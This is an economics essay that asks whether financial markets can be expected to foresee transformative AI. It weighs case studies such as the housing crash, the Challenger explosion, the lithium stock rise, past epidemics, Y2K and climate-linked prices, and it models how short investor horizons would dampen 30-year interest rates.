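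Bank A's analysts thought house prices were unlikely to fall because nationwide prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. They also noted that regional prices had fallen only during deep regional recessions, and that few economists expected a recession. Analysts at another bank pointed out that this record was not adjusted for inflation, and that real house prices had fallen many times.

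In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which prices fell by 30% for half of the homes in a mortgage pool and by 10% for the rest. It predicted losses of only 5.8%, with no downgrades of any bond it considered investment grade. Bank A replied that its estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Both firms still remained optimistic about subprime bonds, the agency because it underestimated the damage from a fall in prices and the bank because it did not expect prices to fall.

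In a comment published alongside Gerardi and colleagues' paper, the economist Deborah Lucas doubted that these reports show what anyone believed. Banks use research to sell securities, and a bank that predicted a housing crash would have been telling clients not to buy its products. She thought that many investors must have known that large losses were possible and taken the risk anyway. Her evidence was that risky debt paid little extra yield even as the amount of it rose sharply. She argued that if investors had simply thought borrowers were safer, rating agencies would not have been rating so much of the new debt as speculative.

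Lucas is right that sales material is poor evidence of private opinion, but other evidence points the same way. Jan Hatzius, an economist who took part in the discussion of the paper, said that most of the market analysts he had spoken to refused to believe that American house prices could fall. Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* attributes a set of 2005 forecasts of losses under different conditions to Lehman Brothers. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, which suggests that it had not privately expected a crash.

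Even if Lucas is right, her explanation does not transfer well to AI. Investors who knowingly bought risky mortgage bonds received a higher yield in return, so a taste for risk could explain their choice. It would not explain why someone who expected explosive growth would buy a 30-year inflation-linked bond at 1.6%, which is far below the return that investor should demand under the Ramsey rule.

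Mistaken beliefs could more easily explain both cases. The banks' analysts relied on a historical record that contained no nationwide fall in house prices, and investors who doubt that AI will transform the economy can point out that no large economy has ever grown by 30% a year. A long record without an event is good evidence that the event is rare, but less reliable when conditions have changed. Lucas noted that the rise in house prices before 2006 was unprecedented.

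A commenter on the 2023 essay suspected that markets showed no sign of expecting transformative AI because traders had never considered AI timelines. The housing record counts against that explanation. Analysts had considered a housing crash and estimated its cost, but they still gave it too little weight. Even if every bond trader had carefully estimated the probability of transformative AI, those estimates could be badly wrong.

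### Whether insiders knew better

According to a popular account of the crisis, people who packaged mortgages knew that the loans were bad and sold them to investors who didn't. If so, prices stayed wrong because the people with the best information made money by keeping it to themselves.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this account by looking at what mortgage professionals did with their own homes. A manager might recommend bad bonds to earn a bonus, but she earns no bonus for buying herself an overpriced house. If she expected a crash, she should have sold her home, or at least avoided buying more housing.

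The researchers selected 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They used public records to trace the managers' home sales and purchases from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same with 400 analysts who covered shares outside homebuilding, many of them at similar firms, and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

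The mortgage managers did not sell early. In 2005 they sold a home without buying a replacement 2.4 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 4.4 for the share analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one more often, 12.1 times per 100 homeowners that year, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the gap in purchases between the managers and the analysts is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between the managers and the lawyers could be. Managers in Southern California, where the boom was bigger, bought at a higher rate than those in New York.

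These purchases cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared the return on each person's actual purchases and sales with the return they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure, the mortgage managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the share analysts. Mortgage managers at firms that created and sold mortgage bonds did six points worse than those at firms that bought them.

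The managers may instead have bought houses because their incomes were rising. Among home buyers, the managers' average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the share analysts. But a manager who foresaw the crash would have known that her bonuses were about to end, and the researchers found little sign that the managers were more cautious relative to their incomes. The researchers also could not tell whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, and the study provides little evidence of managers' views on the poorer neighbourhoods where subprime borrowers lived.

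The firms' own losses also count against the popular account. Foote and colleagues point out that lenders and investment banks kept a lot of mortgage risk, and that their losses nearly brought down the financial system in late 2008. The investors who profited most, including the hedge fund managers Michael Burry and John Paulson, had little or no earlier experience with mortgages.

Calomiris (2008) blames a different conflict of interest, between the asset managers who bought the bonds and the clients whose money they invested. The home purchases are weaker evidence about this conflict. The 239 people in the sample who worked for buyers did about as well with their own homes as the analysts and lawyers did, so they showed neither foresight nor unusual optimism, but they could still have been careless with their clients' money. Bad incentives can also change what people believe, and Cheng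 and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot show why the managers failed to see the crash coming.

This kind of carelessness is the version of the incentive explanation that could apply to AI. A bond trader whose bonus depends on this year's results has little reason to study economic growth in 2045, so prices could be wrong even if she isn't hiding anything. But the study is also a problem for the argument that AI researchers deserve more trust than bond traders because they are closer to the technology. The mortgage managers were closer to the housing market than almost anyone, and they still overestimated how long the boom would last.

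### How pessimists gained a way to bet

An investor who thought in 2003 that houses were too expensive had no good way to act on that belief, apart from selling her own. Nobody can easily borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later. Attempts to create contracts on house prices had failed to attract enough traders. She could bet against the shares of homebuilders, but those might rise even if house prices fell.

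Credit default swaps solved much of this problem, because an investor can buy one without owning the bond or loan it covers. Banks had used them for corporate and government bonds since the 1990s, but the industry did not standardise them for mortgages until late 2005. In 2006 traders could also use the ABX index, which gave a public price for groups of subprime bonds.

*Tranching, CDS, and Asset Prices* (Fostel and Geanakoplos, 2012) models how a new way to bet can change an asset's price even if nobody changes their mind. Every investor starts with one unit of cash and one unit of a risky asset, such as a mortgage bond. The asset will be worth 1 if things go well and less, say 0.2, if they go badly. Suppose investors' estimates of the chance of the good outcome are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

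Without swaps or borrowing, pessimists can only sell the asset and hold cash. Let h be the estimate of the investor who is indifferent between buying and selling. The price p is what the asset is worth to her:

p = h + 0.2(1 − h)

The share 1 − h of investors who are more optimistic than she is spend all their cash on everyone else's assets, so 1 − h = ph. Together the two equations give h ≈ 0.60 and p ≈ 0.68. Sixty per cent of investors think the asset is overpriced, but they have already sold all they own and can't push the price any lower.

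If the optimists can borrow 0.2, the asset's lowest possible value, against each unit, the price rises to about 0.75 because a smaller, more optimistic group of investors can then buy the whole supply.

Swaps have the opposite effect. An optimist can set aside one unit of cash as collateral and promise to pay a pessimist 0.8 if the bad outcome occurs. Ignoring the premium she earns, she ends up with 1 in the good outcome and 0.2 in the bad one, the same as if she had bought the asset. Optimists therefore put some of their money into selling insurance instead of bidding up the asset.

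If investors can split both cash and the asset completely, they can buy a claim on either outcome alone. The optimists then spend all their wealth, (1 − h)(1 + p), on the two available units of good-outcome claims, which cost h each. Setting (1 − h)(1 + p) equal to 2h gives a price of about 0.55, more than a quarter below the price with borrowing, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The order of events in the housing market fits this model. Borrowing and slicing spread before swaps arrived, and house prices peaked within a year of the swaps' arrival. Fostel and Geanakoplos conclude that earlier swaps would have kept prices from rising so high and made the crash milder. But they take the timing of each invention as given, and note that swaps seem to appear in a market only after people recognise that defaults are a serious risk, so growing worry about mortgages could have caused both the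 swaps and the fall in prices.

The lack of instruments for betting against mortgages also cannot explain the whole delay, because risky debt in general stayed expensive for about eighteen months after pessimists could buy standard swaps on mortgages. This explanation is even weaker for AI, since investors who expect real interest rates to rise can already bet against long-term government bonds, which trade in one of the world's largest markets.

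### The cost of being early

Pessimists who found a way to bet against housing still had to choose when to start. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a premium every year until the debt it covers defaults, and in the meantime her clients see only the payments. An investor who borrows shares and sells them loses money while the price rises. She may run out of capital, or the lender may ask for the shares back, before the price falls.

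Predicting the fall in house prices too early could be nearly as bad as being wrong. An index of house prices rose from 100 in 2000 to 200 in 2006, then fell to a little under 140 by the end of 2011. Someone who was convinced that prices were too high and sold her house when the index reached 125 could never have bought it back for less. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170% and then fell by more than 40%, which still left them far above their level in 2000.

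Anyone who bets on AI by selling 30-year bonds faces the same difficulty, possibly for longer. A mortgage pessimist in 2005 could expect to find out within a few years whether she was right, because borrowers would either pay or default. Someone who correctly expects transformative AI in 2040 may have to wait more than a decade for other investors to agree with her.

### Whether the mistake was visible at the time

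We cannot conclude from the housing crash alone that Bank B's 5% estimate was wrong, however foolish it looks in hindsight, because an event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty. Lucas made the same point, even though she believed the risk had been higher.

The crash is some evidence that the chance of a crash had been 25% rather than 5%, because it was five times as likely at the higher figure (a likelihood ratio of five). Someone who had found the two figures equally plausible should afterwards favour 25% by five to one. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because critics chose the housing market as an example after it had crashed, and they don't usually mention the markets where pessimists gave similar warnings and no crash followed.

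The state of economics at the time also counts in the investors' favour. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that at the start of 2005 a reasonable person could be convinced that house prices would not fall substantially. Foote and colleagues say that even at the peak, economic theory gave no clear prediction of where prices were going. The economist Robert Hall disagreed, arguing that house prices had reached record levels relative to rents and incomes, and that similar ratios had predicted falls in the stock market. These ratios were a reason to put the chance of a fall well above 5%, but an investor could not have used them to work out whether prices would turn in 2005 or 2009.

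Investors are harder to defend for the period after house prices started to fall. A third firm, Bank C, published regular updates on house prices, and in headlines it reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "continued stabilization" in March 2007. In September 2007 the bank thought prices were near the bottom. Its November headline began "UGLY!", and by May 2008 it expected prices to fall another 15% within a year. In August 2007 an executive at the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage securities, told investors that he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose a single dollar on them.

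The case that investors were slow is strongest for the year after mid-2006. The monthly figures already showed house prices falling, so nobody needed to predict it. Analysts also knew what a large fall would do to subprime loans, because their own banks had calculated it in 2005. The claim that investors mispriced housing for three years assumes that they should have trusted the pessimists in a debate that economists had not settled.

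The year-long delay began when an official-looking statistic started to worsen and investors explained it away. The closest equivalent for transformative AI would be a sharp rise in measured economic growth, which has not happened. Critics who cite the housing crash to explain low real interest rates must therefore rely on the period before the statistic worsened, when the danger was still a forecast and investors had better reasons to doubt it.

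## Shocks that markets read quickly, and alarms they rightly ignored

People remember COVID-19 and the housing crash because investors were badly wrong about them. Whether the interest-rate argument holds depends on how often calm markets are wrong, and a list of famous failures shows only that they can be.

Suppose experts raise 20 public alarms about dangers to the whole economy, and four of the dangers are real. Prices hardly move before three of those four, which is a poor record, but they also hardly move in 14 of the 16 false alarms. Investors therefore stay calm 17 times and are wrong in three of them. Anyone who heard only about those three failures would greatly overestimate how often calm is a mistake.

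Even so, calm prices would be almost worthless as evidence in this example. An alarm has a 20% chance of being real before anyone looks at prices, and an 18% chance (3 in 17) if prices don't move. If investors had missed only one of the four real dangers, calm prices would cut the chance to 7% (1 in 15). Calm prices are informative only if real dangers usually move them. A market that never reacted to anything would still be right about most alarms, because most alarms are false.

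Defenders of the argument also select their cases. Chow and colleagues support their trust in markets with two events that investors seemed to understand before the public did: the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and a secret hydrogen bomb test. These stories became famous because the prices turned out to be right.

### The Challenger explosion

*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs trading on 28 January 1986 minute by minute. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. The shuttle's four main contractors were all publicly traded.

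| Company | Role | Share of sales from NASA | Lowest point in the first half hour | Change over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.23% | Trading halted | −11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.53% | −5.05% | −2.14% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 10.95% | −8.51% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.86% | −6.12% | −2.48% |

At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The other three companies' shares kept trading, fell steeply and then recovered much of the loss. Thiokol's shares resumed trading at 12:36, about 6% below their price before the explosion, and kept falling. Thiokol's loss for the day was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns, while none of the others lost as much as two standard deviations.

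Investors singled out Thiokol on the afternoon of the Challenger explosion, more than four months before a presidential commission reported, on 9 June, that the seals in the company's boosters had failed in the cold. Their lead over the press was less than a week. The morning after the explosion, the New York Times reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. By 3 February the Wall Street Journal was reporting that NASA suspected a booster. On 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated in public that the seals' material lost its resilience in the cold.

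Thiokol also stood out less clearly in the first hour than in the daily figures. Its shares reopened 6% down, about as far as Rockwell's had fallen at their lowest, and less far than Martin Marietta's. Until then, only the trading halt had set Thiokol apart.

Thiokol's stock may have fallen further simply because the company depended more on NASA, an objection raised in both Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) and Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016). Maloney and Mulherin calculate that if investors had feared only a slowdown in the shuttle programme, Thiokol's larger share of NASA sales would have justified a fall of about 4.5%, but the stock fell nearly 12%. The calculation assumes that a dollar of NASA sales was worth the same to every company, which may not be true. James Surowiecki, who had told the story in a book, conceded in a comment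 at Crooked Timber that dependence on the shuttle might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals.

An earlier study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, 1996), found that within days investors had identified Thiokol as the company most likely to suffer. This finding fits either explanation, since the company at fault was also the most exposed.

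Maloney and Mulherin also argue that the $200 million fall in Thiokol's market value was about the right size. They add up $7 million in legal settlements, a $10 million forfeit, $40 million of profit forgone on repairs, and $150 million of profit lost when the company declined to bid for a new rocket contract. The lost contract makes up nearly three-quarters of the total, but Thiokol decided not to bid in 1988, and no investor could have forecast that on the day of the explosion. The close match therefore depends heavily on hindsight.

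Luck is harder to rule out than the size of the fall suggests. Traders who blamed one of the four companies at random would have been right one time in four, and suspecting the rockets because they were full of burning fuel would have improved their odds. Maloney and Mulherin cite earlier research on airline crashes, which found that the share price of the party at fault also tended to fall. Several crashes are better evidence than one, so this pattern makes pure luck less likely.

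Thiokol's share price was moving towards a fact that some people already knew that day, whereas no engineer knows when transformative AI will arrive. NASA had worried about the seals since at least 1982, and Thiokol's engineers had recommended postponing that morning's launch. But Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by company insiders that day, though junior engineers did not have to report theirs, and they never identified who moved the price. In total, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses.

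### The hydrogen bomb and the price of lithium

In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. He wanted to know which metal was in the new hydrogen bomb, but a colleague refused to tell him. So he used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced the candidate metals, then asked a broker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had soared. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

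He had identified the right metal. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the US exploded its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. It was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected.

The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt its analysis from prices in the Wall Street Journal. Newhard's record contradicts the 2023 interest-rate essay's claims that lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the tests were announced, that shares in producers of other radioactive metals stayed flat, and that the public knew nothing about lithium's role.

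| Period | Lithium Corp. | Beryllium Corp. | American Smelting (thallium) | Metal Hydrides (thorium) | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954, before the test | 73% | 10% | 2% | −12% | 5% |
| 26 February to 30 December 1954 | 224% | 49% | 57% | 84% | 36% |
| Whole of 1954 | 461% | 64% | 61% | 62% | 43% |

The 461% return covers the whole of 1954, including the two months before the test. The other producers' shares rose by more than 60% that year. In March, the month of the test, Lithium Corporation's shares rose by 28%.

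Lithium's possible use in a hydrogen bomb was already public. Popular Science had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a simpler, cheaper hydrogen bomb and named the three companies that produced the metal. There was also good news from ordinary business. Lithium Corporation's profits for the first nine months of 1953 were nearly seven times those of a year earlier, and manufacturers wanted more lithium for greases and ceramics. Newhard doubts that such news alone could explain such a large rise.

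But the more of the rise we attribute to the bomb, the slower investors seem to have reacted. Someone who bought the shares at the end of March, two weeks after the New York Times reported a huge hydrogen explosion, would have made another 153% by the end of December. Newhard replies that prices should move gradually when secrets leak out gradually. That is a reasonable defence of efficient markets, but it implies that investors learned slowly, over most of a year.

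Alchian may also have remembered the rise before the test as larger than it was. In one account, the shares rose from about $2 to $10 in the autumn before the test. In another, they reached $13 in December and stabilised after the bomb went off. The actual price was $3.50 in mid-September and about $5 at the end of December, and it more than tripled after the test.

By his own account he was choosing among four or five metals, so a blind guess had at least a one-in-five chance of being right. Newhard's comparison doesn't settle whether investors were betting on lithium or on one small company that was doing well, because it leaves out the share prices of two other listed lithium producers, Foote Mineral and American Potash.

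### Epidemics that did little economic damage

Neither of those cases threatened the whole economy. Earlier epidemics are a closer comparison for early 2020, and investors are not usually criticized for staying calm during them, because that calm proved roughly right.

SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, spread through parts of Asia in early 2003. *Covid-19 and SARS*, published on 1 March 2020 by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compares the two outbreaks. It removes the part of each country's share returns that followed the world market. On this measure, Chinese shares took about 20 trading days to lose 5% during SARS and about ten during COVID-19. American and Japanese shares each followed roughly the same path in both outbreaks for the first 25 trading days.

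This result damages the case for treating market calm as evidence. For five weeks, the American component of share returns responded in much the same way to an epidemic that was soon over and to one that closed much of the world economy. An investor could hardly have used it to tell which kind was coming. But the measure excludes fears that moved all markets together, so it may miss some of the difference between the two.

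Hong Kong house prices barely moved during SARS, though about 300 residents died and newspapers predicted economic calamity. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Grace Wong found that prices fell by only 1.6% during the epidemic and the following six months, and by about 3% in housing complexes where people had caught the disease. Sales slowed as buyers waited, which turned out to be sensible. But Wong's paper, *Has SARS Infected the Property Market*, suggests that prices held up partly because homes are expensive to trade and owners hate selling at a loss. When a danger passes, a market that was slow to react looks the same as one that judged the risk correctly.

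In June 2009 the WHO declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic. American shares, already recovering from the financial crisis, kept rising for most of that year, so any effect of the virus was too small to stand out. The disease proved milder than health officials had feared. The Ebola epidemic that grew rapidly in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa but hardly spread beyond the region. American share prices fell by several per cent when the first American cases appeared that autumn, then returned to record highs by the end of the year. Investors were also worried about weak growth in Europe, so Ebola explains at most part of the fall.

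Counting COVID-19, investors, at least those outside the affected regions, were roughly right to stay calm in three of the four epidemics. A one-in-four chance of a crash like the one in 2020 would justify a fall in share prices of about 8% at each alarm, while a one-in-twenty chance would justify a fall of less than 2%. Four epidemics are too few to tell which probability is closer to the truth, and they may not be representative, because they are the ones people remember.

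### Insurance against the year 2000

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Banks worried that payments would go astray on 1 January, and that other banks would refuse to lend for fear of this. Investors had no earlier example of this new technological risk to learn from, but they knew its date, so their fears appeared in the price of any loan that ran past it.

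Sundaresan and Wang (2006), in *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets*, found the first signs of Y2K in those prices six months ahead. In two days at the end of June 1999, the gap between six-month and three-month interest rates on loans between banks doubled, because six-month loans now ran into the new year. When three-month loans began to do the same on 29 September, the gap between three-month and one-month rates jumped overnight from 0.13 percentage points to 0.68. In December, the gap between one-month borrowing rates for non-financial companies and for the US Treasury rose from 0.32 points to a peak of 1.16.

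The Federal Reserve Bank of New York responded by auctioning options to bond dealers as insurance. Each option gave its buyer the right to borrow $50 million overnight at 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's target rate. Dealers' ordinary overnight borrowing rate had not risen that far above the target since at least 1991, even at the end of a year, so the options were worth buying only if this year-end might be worse than any in that period. The prices below are for options covering the week around 1 January, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

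| Auction in 1999 | Price | Cost of insuring a $50 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 10 | $139 |
| 27 October | 15 | $208 |
| 3 November | 16 | $222 |
| 10 November | 8 | $111 |
| 17 November | 8 | $111 |
| 23 November | 4 | $56 |
| 1 December | 2 | $28 |

At the peak price, a dealer would have broken even if there were a 10% chance that overnight rates would climb to 3.1 points above the target. Across the seven auctions, dealers paid about $600,000 in total for the right to borrow $223 billion that week. They took the danger seriously enough to insure against it, but by December they thought the insurance was worth very little.

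Short-term rates often jump at the end of a year, so some of the price was unrelated to computers. Sundaresan and Wang compared these options with similar ones for the week before. In three auctions, the new-year options implied about 2.5 times as much volatility as the earlier ones, while the usual ratio at the end of a quarter was about two. They considered this a sign of year-2000 fears but not solid evidence. By the last auction the ratio had fallen to 1.7, perhaps because dealers had become less worried about the computers or because the central bank's promise of cash had reassured them.

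Nothing serious happened on 1 January. Programmers had spent years repairing the systems, so the quiet outcome doesn't prove that the warnings were foolish.

This episode is evidence that investors can price a technological danger without precedent. They started half a year ahead and lowered the price as the danger receded. But they had two advantages that bond investors don't have with AI. Everyone knew the date, so a lender could compare a loan that ended before it with one that ended after it. A central bank also created a contract on exactly that risk. The signs of worry appeared in private lending. In an earlier version of the paper, Sundaresan and Wang reported that the premium investors pay for easily traded government debt did not increase, so that premium alone would not have revealed the worry. They attributed this to the central bank's actions.

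### Which company, or the whole economy?

Both fast cases involved choosing between companies. Traders in 1986 had to decide which of four contractors would suffer most, and Alchian had to find the one metal producer whose shares had soared. Even the evidence Chow and colleagues cite from the Cuban missile crisis is a comparison between companies, in which shares of those with headquarters in likely target cities did worse than others. In January 2020, investors also quickly marked down companies that traded with China, while the American market as a whole kept rising.

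Comparing companies is easier than judging the 30-year real interest rate. A trader who sold Thiokol and bought Lockheed after the Challenger disaster needed no opinion on the future of the economy and could expect to learn within months whether the trade was right. The 30-year rate depends on how fast everyone's income will grow and whether everyone will survive, and there is no unaffected economy to compare it with. The closest AI equivalent of the Challenger trade is buying shares in a chipmaker, which investors have done eagerly.

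The wider sample gives neither side strong support on dangers to the whole economy. The epidemics of 2003, 2009 and 2014 did little damage to the economies whose investors stayed calm, which undercuts the critics' suggestion that calm investors are usually blind. But the defenders still need a case in which prices reflected an economy-wide disaster well before it arrived, and neither Challenger nor lithium is one. Without such cases, the false alarms show mainly that disasters are rare. That is a good reason to start with a low probability for any particular disaster, but it doesn't depend on financial markets.

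## Slow changes that could be forecast: population ageing and a warming climate

Crashes and epidemics happen over weeks or a few years, but the 30-year real interest rate depends partly on what investors think the economy will be like decades from now. Slow changes that experts forecast long in advance are therefore a closer test of the noticing premise. Demographers already know roughly how many ten-year-olds there will be in 2034, and climate scientists have been publishing temperature projections for decades. Economists have checked whether prices reflected such forecasts, with mixed results.

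### Birth cohorts and share returns

Suppose an unusually large number of babies are born in 2004. They will need school buses from 2010, and if few companies make school buses, those companies' profits will rise. Investors who think far enough ahead will bid up the shares in 2004, while investors who look only five years ahead will do so in 2005. An economist can tell the two cases apart because the 2004 birth figures predict which shares will do well the following year only in the second case.

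DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, ran this test on 48 American industries, from child care to funeral homes. To forecast toy demand in 1975 using only what people knew in 1965, they took the number of Americans of each age, made everyone ten years older, and allowed for deaths, births and migration. They then multiplied the number of people in each age group by that group's toy spending in the most recent household survey, and added up the results.

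The population forecasts were good. They accounted for 84% of the variation in how fast different age groups grew over the next five years, and 70% over the five years after that. They did worst for children five to ten years ahead (42%), because many of those children had not yet been born.

Investors had reason to care about these forecasts. In the 20 industries most sensitive to the population's age structure, an extra percentage point of yearly demand growth raised the return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) from about 11% to nearly 14%.

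Between 1974 and 2003, forecasts of demand growth five to ten years ahead predicted these industries' share returns, but forecasts for the next five years did not. An extra percentage point of forecast yearly growth in the later period predicted a return 8.9 points higher in the coming year, after adjusting for market-wide movements. One point is a large difference in demand growth, and a more typical difference between industries (one standard deviation) implies a return about five points higher. The 8.9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points.

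When DellaVigna and Pollet tested each future year separately, they found that demand four to eight years ahead predicted returns, most strongly at seven years. Their explanation is that share prices already reflect changes less than four years away, while investors have not yet started to think about changes more than eight years away. Returns are predictable in between because investors are just starting to notice the changes in that range. Professional forecasts have a similar limit. In 1990, 96% of the companies in a large database of analysts' forecasts had an earnings forecast for two years ahead, but fewer than 10% had one for five years ahead, and the database had no forecasts beyond five years.

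DellaVigna and Pollet doubt that fund managers knew about the birth figures but ignored them because clients judge them on this year's results. A manager would not have had to wait long for a reward. Buying industries with strong long-term demand growth and selling those with weak growth earned about 7% a year after adjusting for the market. DellaVigna and Pollet cannot rule out that these returns compensated for some unmeasured risk, though it would have to be an odd one, connected to demand five to ten years away but not to demand in the next five.

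The finding is less secure than its size suggests. It is only marginally significant after allowing for whatever affected all the industries in a given year, or when the sample goes back to 1939. Industries that serve the elderly show no predictability. The number of old people grew too steadily to provide much of a test, so the evidence comes mainly from only one boom and one bust, the baby boom and the smaller generation after it. Some of the industries were also tiny, such as the bicycle industry, which averaged one or two listed companies.

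### Weather futures and the warming trend

Investors did better with the climate, at least in one small market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange offers futures contracts on the temperature at particular airports. Summer contracts are based on a month's total of "cooling degree days", the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F. A day that averages 85°F adds 20. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 makes $600 if the month ends at 330. Winter contracts use the degrees below 65°F instead.

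*Market expectations of a warming climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) compares the 2001 to 2020 prices of these contracts in eight American cities with climate models and with the temperatures that followed. The prices were taken about four weeks before each month began. Weather forecasts are of little use that far ahead, so the prices show what traders thought normal temperatures for that month had become.

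The price of a summer month rose by an average of 2.4 degree days a year, while the actual count rose by about 3. The price of a winter month fell by about 1 degree day a year, while the actual count fell by about 2. These gaps could easily be chance, because weather varies so much from year to year. Prices also changed smoothly, as the climate models' projections did, instead of jumping after every hot summer. Schlenker and Taylor conclude that traders relied on climate science more than on recent weather.

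February was an exception. From about 2007, prices for Chicago, Cincinnati, Minneapolis and New York began to imply colder Februaries. Climate researchers had just published work on how disturbances high in the atmosphere can affect winter weather, and Schlenker and Taylor take the price change as a sign that traders were following the latest research. But neither measured temperatures nor the older climate models showed February getting colder in those cities, so the traders may have been wrong.

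The main comparison has a weakness that matters more for AI. Prices rose at about the same rate as temperatures, but they would also have done so if they had always been five years out of date. At 3 degree days a year, a five-year lag would have made each summer contract about $300 too cheap without changing the trend. The study is therefore weak evidence on how quickly traders recognised the warming, though it is good evidence that they did not deny it.

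These traders also did not have to look far ahead. The month they were pricing would be over within about two months, and recent summers had already been warmer. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* similarly argues that investors may recognise warming as it happens without believing the more extreme long-term scenarios.

### Drought and food companies

An investor in food companies has to think about the climate over a longer period, because a share's value depends on many years of harvests. *Climate risks and market efficiency* (Hong, Li and Xu, 2019) ranked 31 countries by their long-term trend in drought, using a standard index of soil moisture that goes back to about 1900. Peru and Israel had been getting drier, and New Zealand wetter. For each year from 1985 to 2014, the ranking used only data available at the time.

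The trends predicted food companies' profits. Over the next three years, profits fell by 0.46% of assets in the fifth of countries with the worst trends and rose by 0.61% in the fifth with the best. If investors had taken the trends into account, share prices would already have reflected this difference, and later returns should have been similar in both groups. Instead, food shares returned 0.33% a month more than safe American debt in the drying countries and 0.89% more in the countries with the best trends, a gap of about 7% a year.

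Hong and colleagues got similar results when they ranked the countries only once, at the end of 1984, and kept that ranking for thirty years, which makes it hard to argue that investors lacked the data. But there is reason to doubt the explanation, because investors who were slowly learning about drought should have made smaller mistakes over time, and the gap appears both before and after 2000. Each end of the ranking contains only about six countries, so any lasting difference between the two groups' food companies could produce the same result. The researchers found no significant gap in other industries, which counts against a general difference between the countries but not against one that affects only food.

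The statistical evidence is thin as well. The 95% confidence interval for the monthly gap runs from just above zero to 1.1%. Hong and colleagues urge caution about the sample of 31 countries. In conference slides that share the paper's title, Baolian Wang praised the work but raised small-sample problems and questioned how it estimated the trends.

In a 2016 draft, Hong and colleagues compared countries in drought with countries that were not, and found a gap of 9.2% a year. The gap was larger in countries that had seen little drought before the 1980s. If that result is reliable, it supports the critics of the interest-rate argument, because investors everywhere lack experience of transformative AI.

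### Why the results differ

Both climate studies concern the same warming, so general ignorance of climate change is not enough to explain why one market priced it and the other apparently didn't. A more likely reason is that investors who are wrong find out sooner in one market than in the other. The correct price of every July contract is known by the start of August. Each summer, a trader who ignored ten years of warming would have expected about 30 degree days too few and lost around $600 on each contract she sold.

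An investor who ignores drought gets no such correction. She would have to work out how the trend affects harvests, how harvests affect profits, and how much of the cost a company can pass on to its customers. If the shares do badly, she can blame many other causes. An investor who ignores the birth rate when valuing a toymaker's shares is in the same position.

But part of the difference may come from the tests. The studies of shares looked for returns that an informed investor could have predicted, which would reveal a lasting delay. The comparison of trends in weather futures would have missed such a delay, so the weather traders may have been slow too.

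The 30-year real rate is more like the shares than the weather contracts, because an investor who is wrong about economic growth in 2045 will not find out soon.

### What a short horizon would mean for 30-year rates

If bond investors look only five to eight years ahead, the interest-rate argument is much weaker for transformative AI that arrives later. Suppose, as a simplification, that a bond is worth nothing once transformative AI has arrived, and that investors ignore any chance of its arriving beyond their horizon. An investor who looks five years ahead and sees a 50% chance of arrival within that time will pay half the usual price for a 30-year bond. That discount adds 2.3 percentage points to the yearly rate over the bond's thirty years, far less than in the 2023 essay's model, where the risk continues after the first five years.

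| Timeline at the end of 2022 | Rise in the 30-year rate, five-year horizon | Eight-year horizon | The essay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's timeline (about 45% by 2043) | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 2.3 points | 3.8 points | 13.0 points |

Short-sighted investors could fully accept Cotra's timeline and still raise the 30-year rate by half a percentage point or less, which is too little to detect. Low rates would then be almost no evidence about AI in the 2040s.

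By the same reasoning, the argument still holds for people who expect transformative AI within five years, as long as they look at shorter bonds. A 50% chance that a five-year bond will become worthless should add about 15 percentage points to its yearly yield, and investors who look five years ahead would see that. The table also shows an extreme case, in which investors ignore the distant future. In the version of the model that best fits DellaVigna and Pollet's results, investors partly extrapolate from the years they can see, so a high chance of AI in the next few years would also affect their view of later ones.

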